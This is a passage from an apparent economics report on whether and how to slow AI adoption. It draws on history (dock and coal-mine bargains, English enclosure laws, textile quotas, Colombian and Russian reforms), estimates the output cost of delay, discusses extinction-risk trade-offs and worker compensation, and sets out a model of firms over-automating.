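The British estimates allow a rough test of whether Germany could have helped its miners more cheaply. The largest loss, six years' pay, was worth about £100,000 per miner in 2000 prices, or roughly €160,000 at the exchange rate of the time. Full compensation would therefore have cost about half as much per worker as the lowest estimate of German support, and less than a third as much as the highest. It would not have helped the shops and suppliers that depended on the pits, but it looks like a cheaper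 way to protect miners' incomes than keeping uneconomic mines open for decades. This is consistent with Lehr and Restrepo's argument about wasteful delay.

### Could offices make the same bargain?

Both bargains protected a defined group of workers, identified on the docks by a register and in the mines by company payrolls and a special pension scheme. Closing the group to new members limits the cost and lets retirement reduce the numbers. Workers also need enough power to demand protection. The East German textile industry employed mostly women and foreigners, and Furnaro and colleagues note that it disappeared quickly after reunification, without major protest or programmes to soften its decline.

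Office work as a whole has no such list, and most American office workers outside government have no union to negotiate one. A single employer could still promise its present staff that it would cut jobs only as people left. The speed of the cuts would then depend on staff turnover. A tax office that loses 4% of its staff each year would take 17 years to halve its workforce, while a call centre that loses 30% would take about two. The promise would not help graduates looking for a first job, much as the Ruhr's protection of miners did little for young people who could no longer become miners.

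The West Coast employers could afford to pay because mechanisation saved them several times what the fund cost. AI may save as much in an office. If a model costing $250 a month replaces a clerk who costs $5,000 a month, the employer saves $57,000 in the first year, almost enough to pay the clerk for another year. But a new competitor that never employed clerks would have nobody to compensate and could charge less. The dock employers avoided this problem by bargaining together for the whole coast. Without a similar agreement among firms, or a levy on all of them, the government would have to pay the compensation, as it did in Germany.

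A bargain also has to limit something both sides can count. Dock employers and unions could count hours, tons of cargo and operators per crane. Office employers can count staff and paid hours just as easily, so a limit on job cuts is feasible. Limiting the machines would be harder because an office has no equivalent of one operator per crane. An accountant may use one AI agent in the morning and 20 in the afternoon, and the number of agents is a poor measure of how much of her work they do.

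Outside competition is the biggest obstacle to slowing a single industry. Ships have to be unloaded where they dock, and the ILWU represented longshoremen along the whole Pacific coast, so shippers could not easily avoid the union. Once cargo could be packed into containers elsewhere, some of the work moved inland, and the union struggled to get it back. German coal survived foreign competition for decades only because the public subsidized it. Much office work is more like packing a container than unloading a ship, because a firm can buy the finished work from another company or country.

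Hospitals, schools and government agencies most resemble the docks. They have a known staff, often with a union, and much of their work can't be moved elsewhere. A city government could agree to use AI freely and reduce its clerical staff only through retirement and resignation. An insurance company that made the same promise would risk losing customers to a rival that had not.

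## Earlier attempts to slow a whole economy: enclosure, textile quotas and market reform

The dock and mine agreements each protected the workforce of one industry. Governments have also tried to control the speed of much wider changes. English monarchs tried to slow the conversion of farmland to sheep pasture, rich countries limited textile imports from most of the developing world, and China introduced markets in stages. Colombia and Russia moved quickly instead, and researchers have studied the harm this speed caused.

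### English enclosure

Enclosure gave owners control of land that villagers had shared. Commoners lost the right to graze animals, draw water and cut wood there, according to the University of Oxford's *Enclosing the English Commons*. From the late fifteenth century, many landowners replaced crops with sheep, which needed far fewer workers.

The Crown and Parliament tried to limit enclosure for more than a century. An act of 1488 required owners of farms larger than 20 acres to maintain the buildings needed for growing crops, and a proclamation of 1514 ordered land that had gone out of cultivation since 1485 to be ploughed again, according to Tudor Times' *The English Wool Trade*. An act of 1534 capped most owners' flocks at 2,400 sheep, and further acts followed until 1598.

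The economic historian Karl Polanyi argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that these laws succeeded even though they did not stop enclosure, because they slowed it to a pace people could bear. He thought the harm depended on how fast the economy changed relative to how fast people could adjust, for example by finding work in trades the change had created. Levy Yeyati's comparison of displacement with retraining capacity is a modern version of this idea. According to Law & Liberty's *Polanyi Among the Postliberals*, Polanyi accepted that markets had greatly improved production but objected to the speed of the change.

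Later accounts mostly describe weak enforcement. The Crown relied on local justices to enforce the laws, and most of them were landowners themselves. The first act had little effect, according to Tudor Times, and Li (2018) judges all the legislation from 1489 to 1549 ineffective. Enclosure riots had broken out by the 1530s, and a major rebellion followed in 1549. The economic historian Birnie found that enclosure continued throughout the seventeenth century on a scale that provoked popular risings, including one in the Midlands in 1607 that soldiers put down.

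England also relaxed the laws when landowners struggled. After good harvests in 1619 lowered the price of corn, the government offered pardons to people who had broken the laws, and in 1624 Parliament repealed all but two of the acts, according to The Land Is Ours' *Halting and reversing enclosure in the 1630s*. Officials still prosecuted some enclosers under the common law, and Charles I fined others in the 1630s, partly to raise money.

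None of this disproves Polanyi's claim that enclosure would have gone faster without the laws. Nobody can test the claim directly, because no records show how much cropland became pasture in each decade. In 1983 the historian J. R. Wordie roughly estimated that landowners had enclosed 45% of England by 1500, then only another 2% in the sixteenth century but 24% in the seventeenth.

That timing fits Polanyi's account, since enclosure sped up in the century when Parliament repealed most of the laws. But population growth had been raising the price of grain relative to wool since the mid-sixteenth century, which gave landowners a reason to keep ploughing whatever the law required. The estimate also includes every kind of enclosure, even of land that stayed under crops.

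Parliament had earlier opposed enclosure, but by the last phase it was passing acts that helped landowners to enclose. That phase ran from about 1750 to 1830, according to University of Toronto lecture notes.

### The Multi-Fibre Arrangement

Rich countries limited textile imports for half a century to give their factories and workers time to adjust. *China's Experience Under the Multifiber Arrangement (MFA)* (Brambilla, Khandelwal and Schott, 2007) traces the limits back to 1955, when the United States began to restrain imports from Japan. International quotas on cotton goods followed in 1961, and the Multi-Fibre Arrangement of 1974 extended them to wool and synthetic fibres. Governments called the arrangement temporary, but the quotas lasted until the end of 2004.

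Each quota capped one country's yearly exports of one type of product, such as knitted shirts. American quotas grew by an average of 6% a year, which doubles a quota in 12 years. China's grew by only 1% to 2% a year, and would have taken roughly 35 to 70 years to double. Exporters could move a small part of a quota from one year or product to another. The system therefore limited how fast exports could grow, much like the numerical speed limits that some people now propose for AI.

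Textile quotas did not stop the loss of jobs. Nearly half a million American textile jobs disappeared between 1990 and 2004, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2004). Some of those workers lost their jobs to machines, and others to imports from countries with looser quotas or trade preferences.

The jobs that survived were expensive to protect. The economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott estimated that quotas and tariffs on clothing cost American consumers $21.2 billion in 1990 and saved about 153,000 jobs. That is $139,000 a year for each job, at a time when the average clothing worker earned about $12,000. For textiles, the figure was $202,000. Much of the money went to other people rather than to waste:

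| Where the cost of protecting clothing went | Billions of dollars | Dollars per job saved |
|---|---|---|
| American clothing producers | 9.9 | 65,000 |
| US government, as tariff revenue | 3.5 | 23,000 |
| Holders of quota rights, mostly foreign exporters | 5.4 | 35,000 |
| Nobody (pure waste) | 2.3 | 15,000 |

The country as a whole lost about $50,000 per job. A tariff that reduced imports by the same amount would have given the US government the $5.4 billion that went to exporters and cut the national loss to about $15,000 per job, not much more than a clothing worker's pay.

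### How production got round the quotas

Because each quota covered one country and one type of product, exporters looked for countries and products without quotas. In 1979, when South Korea faced tight quotas and Bangladesh had none, the South Korean company Daewoo helped a Bangladeshi firm called Desh set up a clothing factory and trained its staff. The United States imposed quotas on Bangladesh in 1985, after the country's exports had grown rapidly. Brambilla and colleagues found that between 1984 and 2004 more than 60% of Bangladesh's American quotas were binding, meaning that it used over 90% of what they allowed. The share was under 30% for South Korea, Taiwan and Malaysia, which had moved to more sophisticated goods.

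As factories moved to new countries, governments extended the quotas to them, eventually covering 73 countries, according to the Maquila Solidarity Network's *Multi-Fibre Arrangement* (2005). Limits on cotton in the 1960s also encouraged exporters to switch to synthetic fibres. Later limits on synthetics encouraged the use of silk blends and ramie, a plant fibre, until governments extended the quotas to those in 1986.

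The ceilings were set in square metres of cloth rather than dollars, so an exporter at its limit could still earn more by shipping better clothes. When the last quotas ended, the average price of the Chinese goods they had restricted fell by 41%, partly because exporters returned to lower-quality goods.

Leakage also created new supporters for the quotas. Small exporting countries that could not match China's prices now had a guaranteed share of the American market, so quotas meant to protect American factories also protected factories in Africa and Central America.

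### The surge of 2005

In 1994 governments agreed to remove the quotas in four steps over ten years. Each importing country had to free a set share of its 1990 import volume at each step, but could choose which products to free first:

| Start of step | Share of 1990 import volume freed | Rise in China's exports of those goods to the US after its quotas ended |
|---|---|---|
| January 1995 | 16% | 42% |
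| January 1998 | 17% | 32% |
| January 2002 | 18% | 305% |
| January 2005 | 49% | 271% |

China joined the World Trade Organization only in December 2001, so the United States lifted its quotas on the first three groups of Chinese goods together in January 2002.

The steps were much less gradual than they looked. The agreement covered 17.1 billion square metres of American imports, but only 12.2 billion had ever been under quota. The other 29% was enough to fill most of the first two steps. The United States began with products that had no quotas to lift, such as tents and life jackets, and left almost half of the volume, including many of the most sensitive products, for the last day.

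China's textile and clothing exports to the United States rose by 39% in 2005, and by 270% for goods whose quotas had just ended. Exports from nearly every other region fell. Several years of strong export growth in sub-Saharan Africa abruptly reversed. Whalley found that other Asian suppliers generally kept their share of the American market, and that countries with trade preferences, such as Mexico, had the largest losses.

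American consumers gained from the end of the textile quotas, which had cost them about $9.8 billion in 2004, or nearly $90 per household. But domestic manufacturers successfully lobbied for new limits on 22 groups of Chinese products, and these limits lasted until the end of 2008.

The surge in Chinese exports is good evidence that the quotas had slowed imports. It is also evidence that ten years' notice did not produce a gradual exit. The schedule was based on the volume of trade covered, when it should have been based on how far each step loosened quotas that were restricting imports. A schedule for relaxing a limit on AI could fail in the same way if it began by allowing uses that no firm wanted.

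### Colombia's trade opening

Until 1990, Colombia protected its manufacturers with tariffs that averaged 40%, and other barriers and surcharges raised the effective rate to 75%. President César Gaviria's government planned to lower these barriers gradually, but then sped up because it feared that a slow reform would not persuade firms to restructure and that opponents might stop it halfway. By 1992, the effective rate in most industries was about 25%.

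Lehr and Restrepo describe this as a cut of 37.5% in two years, but they also report an average fall of 45 percentage points, which is 60% of the starting level. Imports rose immediately, from 10% of GDP in 1989 to 15% in 1993.

Lehr and Restrepo used the model behind their automation tax to work out a better path for Colombia's tariff cuts. They inferred from how wages fell in industries that lost protection that only about 3% of the affected workers could move to other work each year. At that rate, a quarter of the original tariff should have remained in 2000. A cut as fast as Colombia's would have made sense only if 20% of the workers could move each year.

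The path they recommend is less gradual than it sounds. They count only the part of the tariff above the level at which Colombia eventually settled, and this excess started at about 40%. The best policy would have cut the excess to between 6% and 14% almost immediately, then removed the rest over several decades.

The benefit of going slower is also modest. In the model, the actual reform left workers in the disrupted industries, 3.4% of the workforce, worse off by the equivalent of 10% to 12% of their consumption. All other workers gained 2.4%. The slower reform would have reduced the losses by 1 to 2 percentage points and the other workers' gains by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

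Lehr and Restrepo find the slower path better because they treat an extra dollar as more valuable to someone whose consumption has fallen sharply. If a percentage point counted the same for everyone, the slower path would be worse, because even the most favourable of these figures give an average gain of 0.07% of consumption across the whole workforce and an average loss of 0.10%.

Their model also leaves out lobbying, the danger that made Gaviria hurry. If a tariff is due to fall over 30 years, the industries it protects have that long to lobby for an extension. The textile manufacturers got an extension even after the final deadline had passed.

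### Privatisation and mortality in Russia

Russia privatized much of its state industry within a few years of the Soviet Union's collapse. Deaths rose by 40% between 1990 and 1994, and male life expectancy fell from 64.2 to 57.6 years, according to Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller.

In *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, Stuckler, King and McKee (2009) tested whether the speed of privatisation contributed to the crisis. They compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 in post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. They defined mass privatisation as transferring at least a quarter of a country's large state enterprises to private owners within two years through vouchers and giveaways. It was associated with a 12.8% increase in male mortality and a 56% increase in male unemployment, and they suggested that unemployment was one cause of the higher mortality. The link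 between mass privatisation and mortality was not statistically significant in countries where more than 45% of people belonged to a social organisation, such as a church or a union.

The economist John Earle and the political scientist Scott Gehlbach tried to replicate the result in *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010). They concentrated on the former Soviet Union, where the original link appeared, and made three changes:

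- They recoded the measure of mass privatisation to match its published definition.
- They allowed one or two years for privatisation to affect death rates.
- They took account of each country's long-term trend in mortality.

Any one of these changes substantially weakened the link, and any two removed it. When the analysis included both the two-year delay and the long-term trends, privatisation was associated with lower mortality. Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski (2010) also rejected the finding in *Did mass privatisation really increase post-communist male mortality?*, using the same data as the original study.

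Earle also disputed the suggested cause. In CEPR's *Mass privatisation and mortality*, he described records of nearly every manufacturing firm that Hungary, Romania, Russia and Ukraine had inherited from the socialist period, which showed that privatised firms did not systematically cut jobs. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that many of the deaths resulted instead from the end of Mikhail Gorbachev's late-1980s campaign against alcohol. Death rates fell during the campaign and later rose most in the regions where people drank most.

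Stuckler, King and McKee then joined a larger team that compared towns within Russia, which avoids many of the differences between countries. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) covered 20 towns that each depended on one large enterprise. In ten of them, the enterprise had transferred at least 90% of its shares to private owners within two years. In the other ten, which were similar to the first group before the reforms, it had never transferred as much as half in any two years. Interviewers asked residents about the lives and deaths of their parents, siblings and partners. Between 1992 and 1998, mortality among working-age men was 13% higher in the towns that privatised quickly than in those that privatised slowly.

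The comparison of towns is better evidence than the comparison of countries. The two groups of towns had similar death rates between 1985 and 1991, and there was no difference among relatives who had lived elsewhere for much of the 1990s. Fast privatisation could have raised death rates even without job losses, because the big enterprises had also provided housing, health care and child care, which often ended with privatisation. But the comparison covers only 20 towns, the plausible range for the effect runs from 1% to 26%, and people were recalling events from two decades earlier. Fast privatisation seems more likely than not to have been harmful, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

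### Why Russia and China are hard to compare

China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year between 1978 and 1994, while Russia's collapsed after 1990, and many people have concluded that slow reform works better. China did reform in stages, keeping its planned economy running while a market economy grew beside it. State firms had to deliver a planned quota at official prices but could sell anything beyond it at market prices. For example, a steelworks that owed the state 100 tons could sell the next 20 for whatever buyers would pay.

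*Structural Factors in the Economic Reforms of China, Eastern Europe* (Sachs, Woo and colleagues, 1994) attributes the difference to the starting points of the Chinese and Soviet economies. In 1978, 71% of Chinese workers were in farming, far more than the farms needed, and most had no subsidies. New industries could hire them without taking workers from other employers. Most Soviet workers already had subsidised state jobs and would not leave them even for more productive firms. New employers there could grow only if old ones shrank.

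Popov (2007), in *Shock Therapy versus Gradualism Reconsidered*, points to Vietnam, which resembled China but freed most of its prices at once in 1989. Like China, it avoided a slump. Both governments could still enforce their own rules, whereas the Soviet state was collapsing. Among the Soviet successor states, Uzbekistan reformed slowly and lost 18% of its output between 1990 and 1995, while the Baltic states reformed faster and lost between 36% and 60%.

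Popov finds that distorted industry and trade, weak institutions and inflation account for most of the differences in output across 28 countries. Once he controls for these, the extent of liberalisation has no statistically significant effect on the slump. He still thinks speed probably made the slump worse, because freeing prices all at once required more labour and capital to move than the economy could manage. Further liberalisation helped during the recovery.

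China's method might not have worked in Russia even if Russia's leaders had wanted it. Popov describes a theory in which a weakening state can no longer make firms deliver their quotas. The firms sell to private buyers at higher prices instead, and state factories that depend on those supplies run short. Gradual reform therefore needs a government that can enforce the controls it has not yet lifted.

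China also postponed some of the job losses from market reform. Its state firms laid off more than 25 million workers over about five years, starting in the late 1990s. By then, private and foreign-owned companies had grown large enough to hire many of them.

### What recurs

How long a limit lasted seems to have depended more on who wanted it than on whether people had finished adjusting. Textile quotas cost each American household less than $100 a year, too little for most people to notice, but were worth a great deal to each protected manufacturer. Restrictions described as temporary therefore lasted from 1955 to 2008. The laws against enclosure protected villagers with little political power, and Parliament repealed most of these laws when landowners were short of money. A limit on AI that mainly protected licensed professionals or established firms might be very hard to remove, while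 one that protected call-centre staff might not last long enough to help them.

Time alone did little for the workers. The 1974 agreement asked importing countries to adopt policies to help their industries adjust, but it set no targets, and the most sensitive products still had quotas 30 years later. China used its time better because new employers were growing throughout, so the government did not have to retrain workers for jobs that might appear later.

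Activity also moved to countries, fibres and private buyers that the rules did not cover. Governments then widened the rules, usually some years after production had moved. They could count shirts at the border, but AI services will be harder to count.

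## What slower adoption would cost

A pace limit delays whatever AI would have added to the economy. The size of the loss depends on how large that addition would be, and economists' estimates range from about 1% of output to growth with no obvious ceiling.

### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose AI will eventually raise output by a fraction $G$, and the gain arrives in proportion to adoption. While adoption stands at $a$, the economy misses $G(1-a)$ of a year's output each year. On the logistic curve, $(1-a)\,dt$ equals $da/(\kappa a)$, so the total shortfall from a starting share $a_0$ is

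$$G\int_0^\infty (1-a)\,dt \;=\; \frac{G}{\kappa}\int_{a_0}^{1}\frac{da}{a} \;=\; \frac{G\,\ln(1/a_0)}{\kappa}$$

No economy could adopt AI fully at once, so the useful comparison is between two realistic paths. If AI eventually raises output by 7% and adoption starts at 5%, a path with a speed parameter of 0.3 loses 70% of one year's output relative to immediate full adoption, and a path with 1.0 loses 21%. Choosing the slower path therefore costs about half of one year's output, or about $15 trillion for an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of the American one. Most of that loss comes in the first 15 years.

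| Eventual gain in output | Lost on slow path | Lost on fast path | Cost of choosing the slow path | The same, discounted at 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 7% | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| 35% | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 |

*All losses are in years of output at its level before the gain.*

Discounting cuts the cost by a little over a quarter, and starting from 10% adoption instead of 5% cuts it by about as much. The assumed gain matters far more because the cost is proportional to it. In every row, the slow path costs as much as going without AI's entire benefit for seven years.

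### How large the gain might be

The lowest official figure comes from the Congressional Budget Office, which expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth in most of the private sector over the coming decade. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) illustrates larger effects on top of that, without attaching probabilities to them. An extra 0.5 points a year would raise output by about 5% after ten years and 16% after thirty, and an extra 1 point would raise it by 9% and 35%. By the same scaling, the budget office's figure implies a gain of about 1% after ten years. Furman, in *Regulating AI*, reports a range of 0.1 to 1 point a year.

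If AI produced no gains beyond these, the slow path would cost between 7% of one year's output and nearly two and a half years' output.

Other forecasts are much higher. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Growth would then depend on how fast the economy could add computers and robots, and could approach 20% to 30% a year. The formula does not apply in that case because there is no final gain to multiply. If an economy that could grow by 25% a year grows by only 2% for one year, it is 18% smaller at every later date than it would otherwise have been.

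According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), the low estimates are based only on what recent models can do and allow for slow adoption, while the high ones assume that AI will improve itself. The low estimates therefore go out of date as models improve, and the high ones may give too little weight to bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews research on these "weak links", the steps in production or research that AI cannot speed up and that hold back everything else, but it also cites a model in which growth still explodes if automation advances fast enough.

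A 7% gain in output is a reasonable middle estimate for AI not much better than today's, but using it alone would understate the expected cost of slower adoption, because AI might raise output far more. A one-in-ten chance that AI doubles output adds 0.7 years of output to the expected cost, more than the whole cost in the 7% case.

### Who would bear the cost

Who bears the loss from slower adoption depends on who would have received the extra output. In the mildest of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, everyone's income rises by the same proportion, so delay costs everyone. In their most disruptive scenario, the whole gain goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population, and people who keep their jobs gain only some extra government services, so a pace limit would cost most people very little. A limit would cost customers more if competition turned the savings from AI into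 lower prices. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) raises this possibility as a reason to doubt AI companies' share prices.

Sick people could lose the most, and output figures mostly leave out their loss. Furman lists cancer deaths from delayed drugs, crashes that driverless cars would have prevented, and slower progress on grid batteries among the risks of slowing AI. About three million Americans die each year. If AI eventually prevented 1% of those deaths and the benefit grew in step with adoption, about 210,000 more people would die on the slow path. At $10 million a life, a figure economists often use, that is a loss of $2.1 trillion. If AI prevented 10%, the loss would be $21 trillion, more than the lost output in the 7% case.

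A limit that covers only the replacement of workers could avoid these losses, because a drug company could still use AI to search for molecules. A cap on computing power is harder to restrict to worker replacement. Furman also wants regulators to compare AI with people rather than with perfection. A rule that kept driverless cars off the road until they never crashed would lead to more deaths if the cars were already safer than human drivers.

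Governments would lose part of the missing output as tax revenue. At the average federal rate of 20.6% that Dynan and colleagues cite, $15 trillion of lost output means about $3 trillion less revenue. The $3 trillion is part of the $15 trillion, so the two should not be added together, and a tax on AI would recover some of the lost revenue. An extra 0.5 points of productivity growth for thirty years would leave federal debt lower by 39% of GDP, about half of the projected rise. Only two of those 39 points come from higher revenue relative to GDP, while 30 come from spending growing more slowly than the economy, which Dynan and colleagues doubt politicians would allow.

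Administrative costs would probably be small. If a million firms each spent $10,000 a year on compliance, the total over 15 years would be $150 billion, or 1% of the lost output. But $10,000 matters much more to a firm with five employees than to one with 5,000, and rules that large firms can easily afford protect them from smaller competitors. Furman compares this danger to medieval guilds and to laws that require hospitals to get permission to expand. Customers then pay higher prices, and some people who would have started competing firms never do. Furman also blames Europe's AI rules for slowing progress there, but the study he cites is about a privacy law's effect on venture investment.

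### Could the economy use AI any faster?

Some advocates of a slowdown think it would sacrifice little because the economy cannot absorb AI as fast as developers improve it. Prices, contracts, courses and careers adjust over five to ten years. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, firms had barely begun to use the version of ChatGPT released a few months earlier. On this view, OpenAI could have held GPT-4 back for years without reducing the economy's gains, since firms needed time to reorganise rather than better models.

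The first half of the argument holds up fairly well. The Census Bureau's survey found just under 4% of American firms using AI in September 2023 and about 10% two years later, before the Bureau changed the question. If every firm eventually uses AI, this implies a speed parameter of about 0.5, and the move from 10% to 90% would take a little over eight years. Historical experience also supports this half of the argument. Growiec and Prettner note that a new general-purpose technology can leave productivity flat or falling for a long time while firms reorganize their work around it.

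Holding back new models can delay economic benefits even when firms have not fully adopted the old ones. A company that starts using AI in 2026 can go straight to the current model without adopting earlier ones first, much as some countries adopted mobile phones without building many landlines. Better models also create new uses. Firms could not have handed long programming tasks to the 2022 version of ChatGPT, however much they reorganised. Holding back GPT-4 and its successors would have delayed such uses and whatever firms learned from their early attempts.

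A limit on adoption has an effect only if it makes firms adopt AI more slowly than they otherwise would, and that reduces output. If firms would take eight years anyway, a limit that allows eight years has no cost or effect. A limit that stretches the transition to 15 years slows it, but at the cost of lost output. The slow pace of adoption is a better argument for limiting capability, since a pause in training new models might cost little for a year or two while firms are still learning to use the old ones.

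### Growth and the risk of extinction

So far the calculation has valued every dollar of extra output equally. This becomes unreasonable when the gain is very large, because a person whose income has already risen tenfold benefits much less from another dollar. The Stanford economist Charles Jones shows in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) how much this diminishing benefit matters when growth is weighed against a lower risk of human extinction.

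In the simpler model of the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society should continue as long as

$$\delta\, v(c) \;\le\; g, \qquad v(c)=\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}$$

Here $g$ is growth, $\delta$ is the yearly risk, $u(c)$ is a person's well-being from consumption $c$, and $u'(c)$ is the extra well-being from one more unit. The ratio $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, based on $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 of consumption. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, society should stop when the ratio reaches 10. People become less willing to take the risk as they get richer because they have more well-being to lose and gain less from each extra unit of consumption.

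A parameter $\gamma$ sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. When $\gamma$ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being has a ceiling.

| $\gamma$ | Years of AI-driven growth | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
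| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

At a yearly risk of 2%, society should stop at once in all three cases. Jones made up both risk figures to show how the model behaves, so the table does not estimate the actual danger.

Jones then considers a single gamble, in which society either adopts AI and faces the whole risk immediately or never adopts it. When $\gamma$ is 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7%. On the model's scale, well-being is 6 today and can't exceed 7, so infinite consumption adds one seventh of the final total, or about 14%. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually deliver much of that gain without AI, which halves the acceptable risk to 7%.

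If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk with 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 29%, because people would be weighing one risk of death against another. The case against slowing AI is therefore stronger if AI's main benefit is better medicine than if it is cheaper goods.

Jones's models address whether to use AI rather than how fast, but the same numbers can be used to estimate the loss from delay. When $\gamma$ is 2, postponing infinite consumption by a year loses one seventh of a year's well-being. With the effective discount rate of 2% that Jones assumes, the whole future is worth 50 such years, so the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 0.3 percentage points. If AI would also halve the death rate, the threshold rises to about 0.7 points. For the slow path with an eventual gain of 7%, the threshold is around 0.15 points for the entire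 transition. When $\gamma$ is 1, infinite consumption has infinite value, so no delay is worthwhile.

Most economists use values above 1, which makes the losses from delay look small relative to those from extinction. Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion across a broader set of scenarios. Their planner would spend a great deal to reduce the risk and might refuse to develop AI that surpasses people at everything if the risk could not be eliminated. If well-being has no upper limit, the planner may develop such AI anyway, but would still spend heavily on safety.

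All of this assumes that delay reduces the risk. Jones suggests that it may be best to wait while safety research makes AI less dangerous, and to proceed once research can achieve no more. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, a post on the EA Forum, calculated how long such a pause should last. Its author reported in August 2025 that a programming error had affected the results, and that the corrected results favoured a pause in some of the cases. A limit that slowed the replacement of clerks would reduce the risk only if it also slowed the development or use of the dangerous systems.

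### Paying workers instead

A government worried about jobs could let AI adoption proceed at full speed and compensate the people it harms. Litan proposes one such scheme in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, published by Brookings. The cost of any such scheme depends mainly on how much of each worker's loss it covers.

The wage insurance in Trade Adjustment Assistance is a cheap model. It paid workers aged 50 and over half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years. A displaced worker whose pay fell from $65,000 to $50,000 would receive $7,500 a year, or $15,000 in total. On Levy Yeyati's fast path, about 54 million Americans would lose their jobs to AI and about 40 million of them would return to work. Paying that much to all 40 million, whatever their age, would cost $600 billion, or 2% of one year's output.

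That would replace only a small part of what they lose. Compensating all 54 million in full would cost about $5.9 trillion if they lost an average of 1.7 years' pay, as in the American study of mass layoffs. This is well below the $15 trillion cost of the slow path when AI's gain is 7%. If they lost six years' pay, as the worst-hit British miners did, full compensation would cost $21 trillion.

Delay reduces output, while compensation mostly moves money from taxpayers to workers. If raising and distributing each dollar wastes 30 cents, the $5.9 trillion scheme costs society about $1.8 trillion. But compensation does not replace the work lost when people leave the labour force. Levy Yeyati's break-even figure of 7.2% allows for that loss. If AI's gain is below that figure, no way of sharing it can make the fast path as good as the slow one.

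In Dynan and colleagues' third scenario, AI keeps about three million Americans out of work at any time and raises output by 5% after a decade. Paying each of these workers half of a $65,000 salary would cost about $100 billion a year. The extra output would be worth $1.5 trillion a year and would bring in almost $400 billion in taxes at the rates Dynan and colleagues assume.

Delivering support is therefore a bigger obstacle than paying for it. Trade Adjustment Assistance failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). Solon and Gramm, writing for the Hudson Institute, say that past schemes did little for workers in transition and raised costs for everyone else. But Dynan and colleagues review research finding that the programme's training and other support raised participants'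 earnings for most of a decade, and that eligibility for wage insurance substantially increased employment in the short run. Training programmes in general have a mixed record, and those tied to local employers who are hiring work best.

Deciding who qualifies is another difficulty. If wage insurance covered only workers harmed by AI, they would have to show that AI was the cause, which is often hard to prove. Unemployment insurance doesn't require that proof, but it usually ends after 26 weeks, and longer benefits weaken the incentive to look for work. *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (Bruenig, 2026) argues that governments already know how to support people without jobs, since most people at any time are children, retired or otherwise not working, and that more productive technology makes this support easier to afford.

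Some losses are hard to compensate with money. Dynan and colleagues cite research in which long-serving male workers who lost their jobs had much higher death rates in the following year, and some of the effect remained two decades later. In a survey of 12,000 Americans, 67% thought that a world where robots did most jobs would be mostly bad because people need work for purpose and dignity. Money does not address that concern, and a slow transition would only postpone the loss if the jobs eventually disappear.

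Compensation also has to exist before people need it. On the fast path, displacement peaks about two years after adoption reaches 10%. American workers who lost their jobs after June 2022 cannot use Trade Adjustment Assistance because its authorisation lapsed. A government could freeze adoption for a year while it set up a replacement. If the eventual gain is 7% and adoption is at 5%, the freeze would cost about $2 trillion, far less than the slow path.

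## Keeping firms and countries from breaking the limit

A pace limit that is easy to evade still has drawbacks but protects few jobs. Even firms and countries that would be better off if everybody complied can be tempted to evade it. Inspections may be enough if each would comply once it knew the others were complying, but if each would cheat regardless, somebody has to punish cheating enough to deter it.

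### Why firms may automate too much

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model firms that would break the limit. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the savings. The worker then has less to spend, but other firms bear most of the lost sales.

Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it and $30 when AI does it. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on this industry's products. Automating a task then saves $70 and costs the industry $35 in sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use these proportions as an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose also that the cost of installing AI starts at zero and rises by $1 per task with each percentage point of a firm's work that it automates. Each firm will then automate the share

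$$\alpha = \frac{s-\ell/N}{k}$$

where $s$ is the saving per task, $\ell$ is the industry's lost sales, $N$ is the number of firms and $k$ is the installation cost of the last task, here $100. If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss and automate $(s-\ell)/k$, or 35%.

| | Lost sales each firm counts, per task | Share automated | Profit gained, averaged over all tasks | Corrective tax per automated task |
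|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms deciding together | $35.00 | 35% | $6.13 | None |
| 2 firms | $17.50 | 52.5% | $4.59 | $17.50 |
| 10 firms | $3.50 | 66.5% | $1.16 | $31.50 |
| 100 firms | $0.35 | 69.7% | $0.12 | $34.65 |

With 100 firms, over-automation eliminates nearly all the profit that AI could have brought them. If AI saved only $20 per task and cost nothing to install, ten competing firms would each automate everything, and each would lose $35 in sales for every $20 it saved. Foreseeing this would not stop them, because automating is each firm's best choice whatever its rivals do.

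### Why most remedies fail in the model

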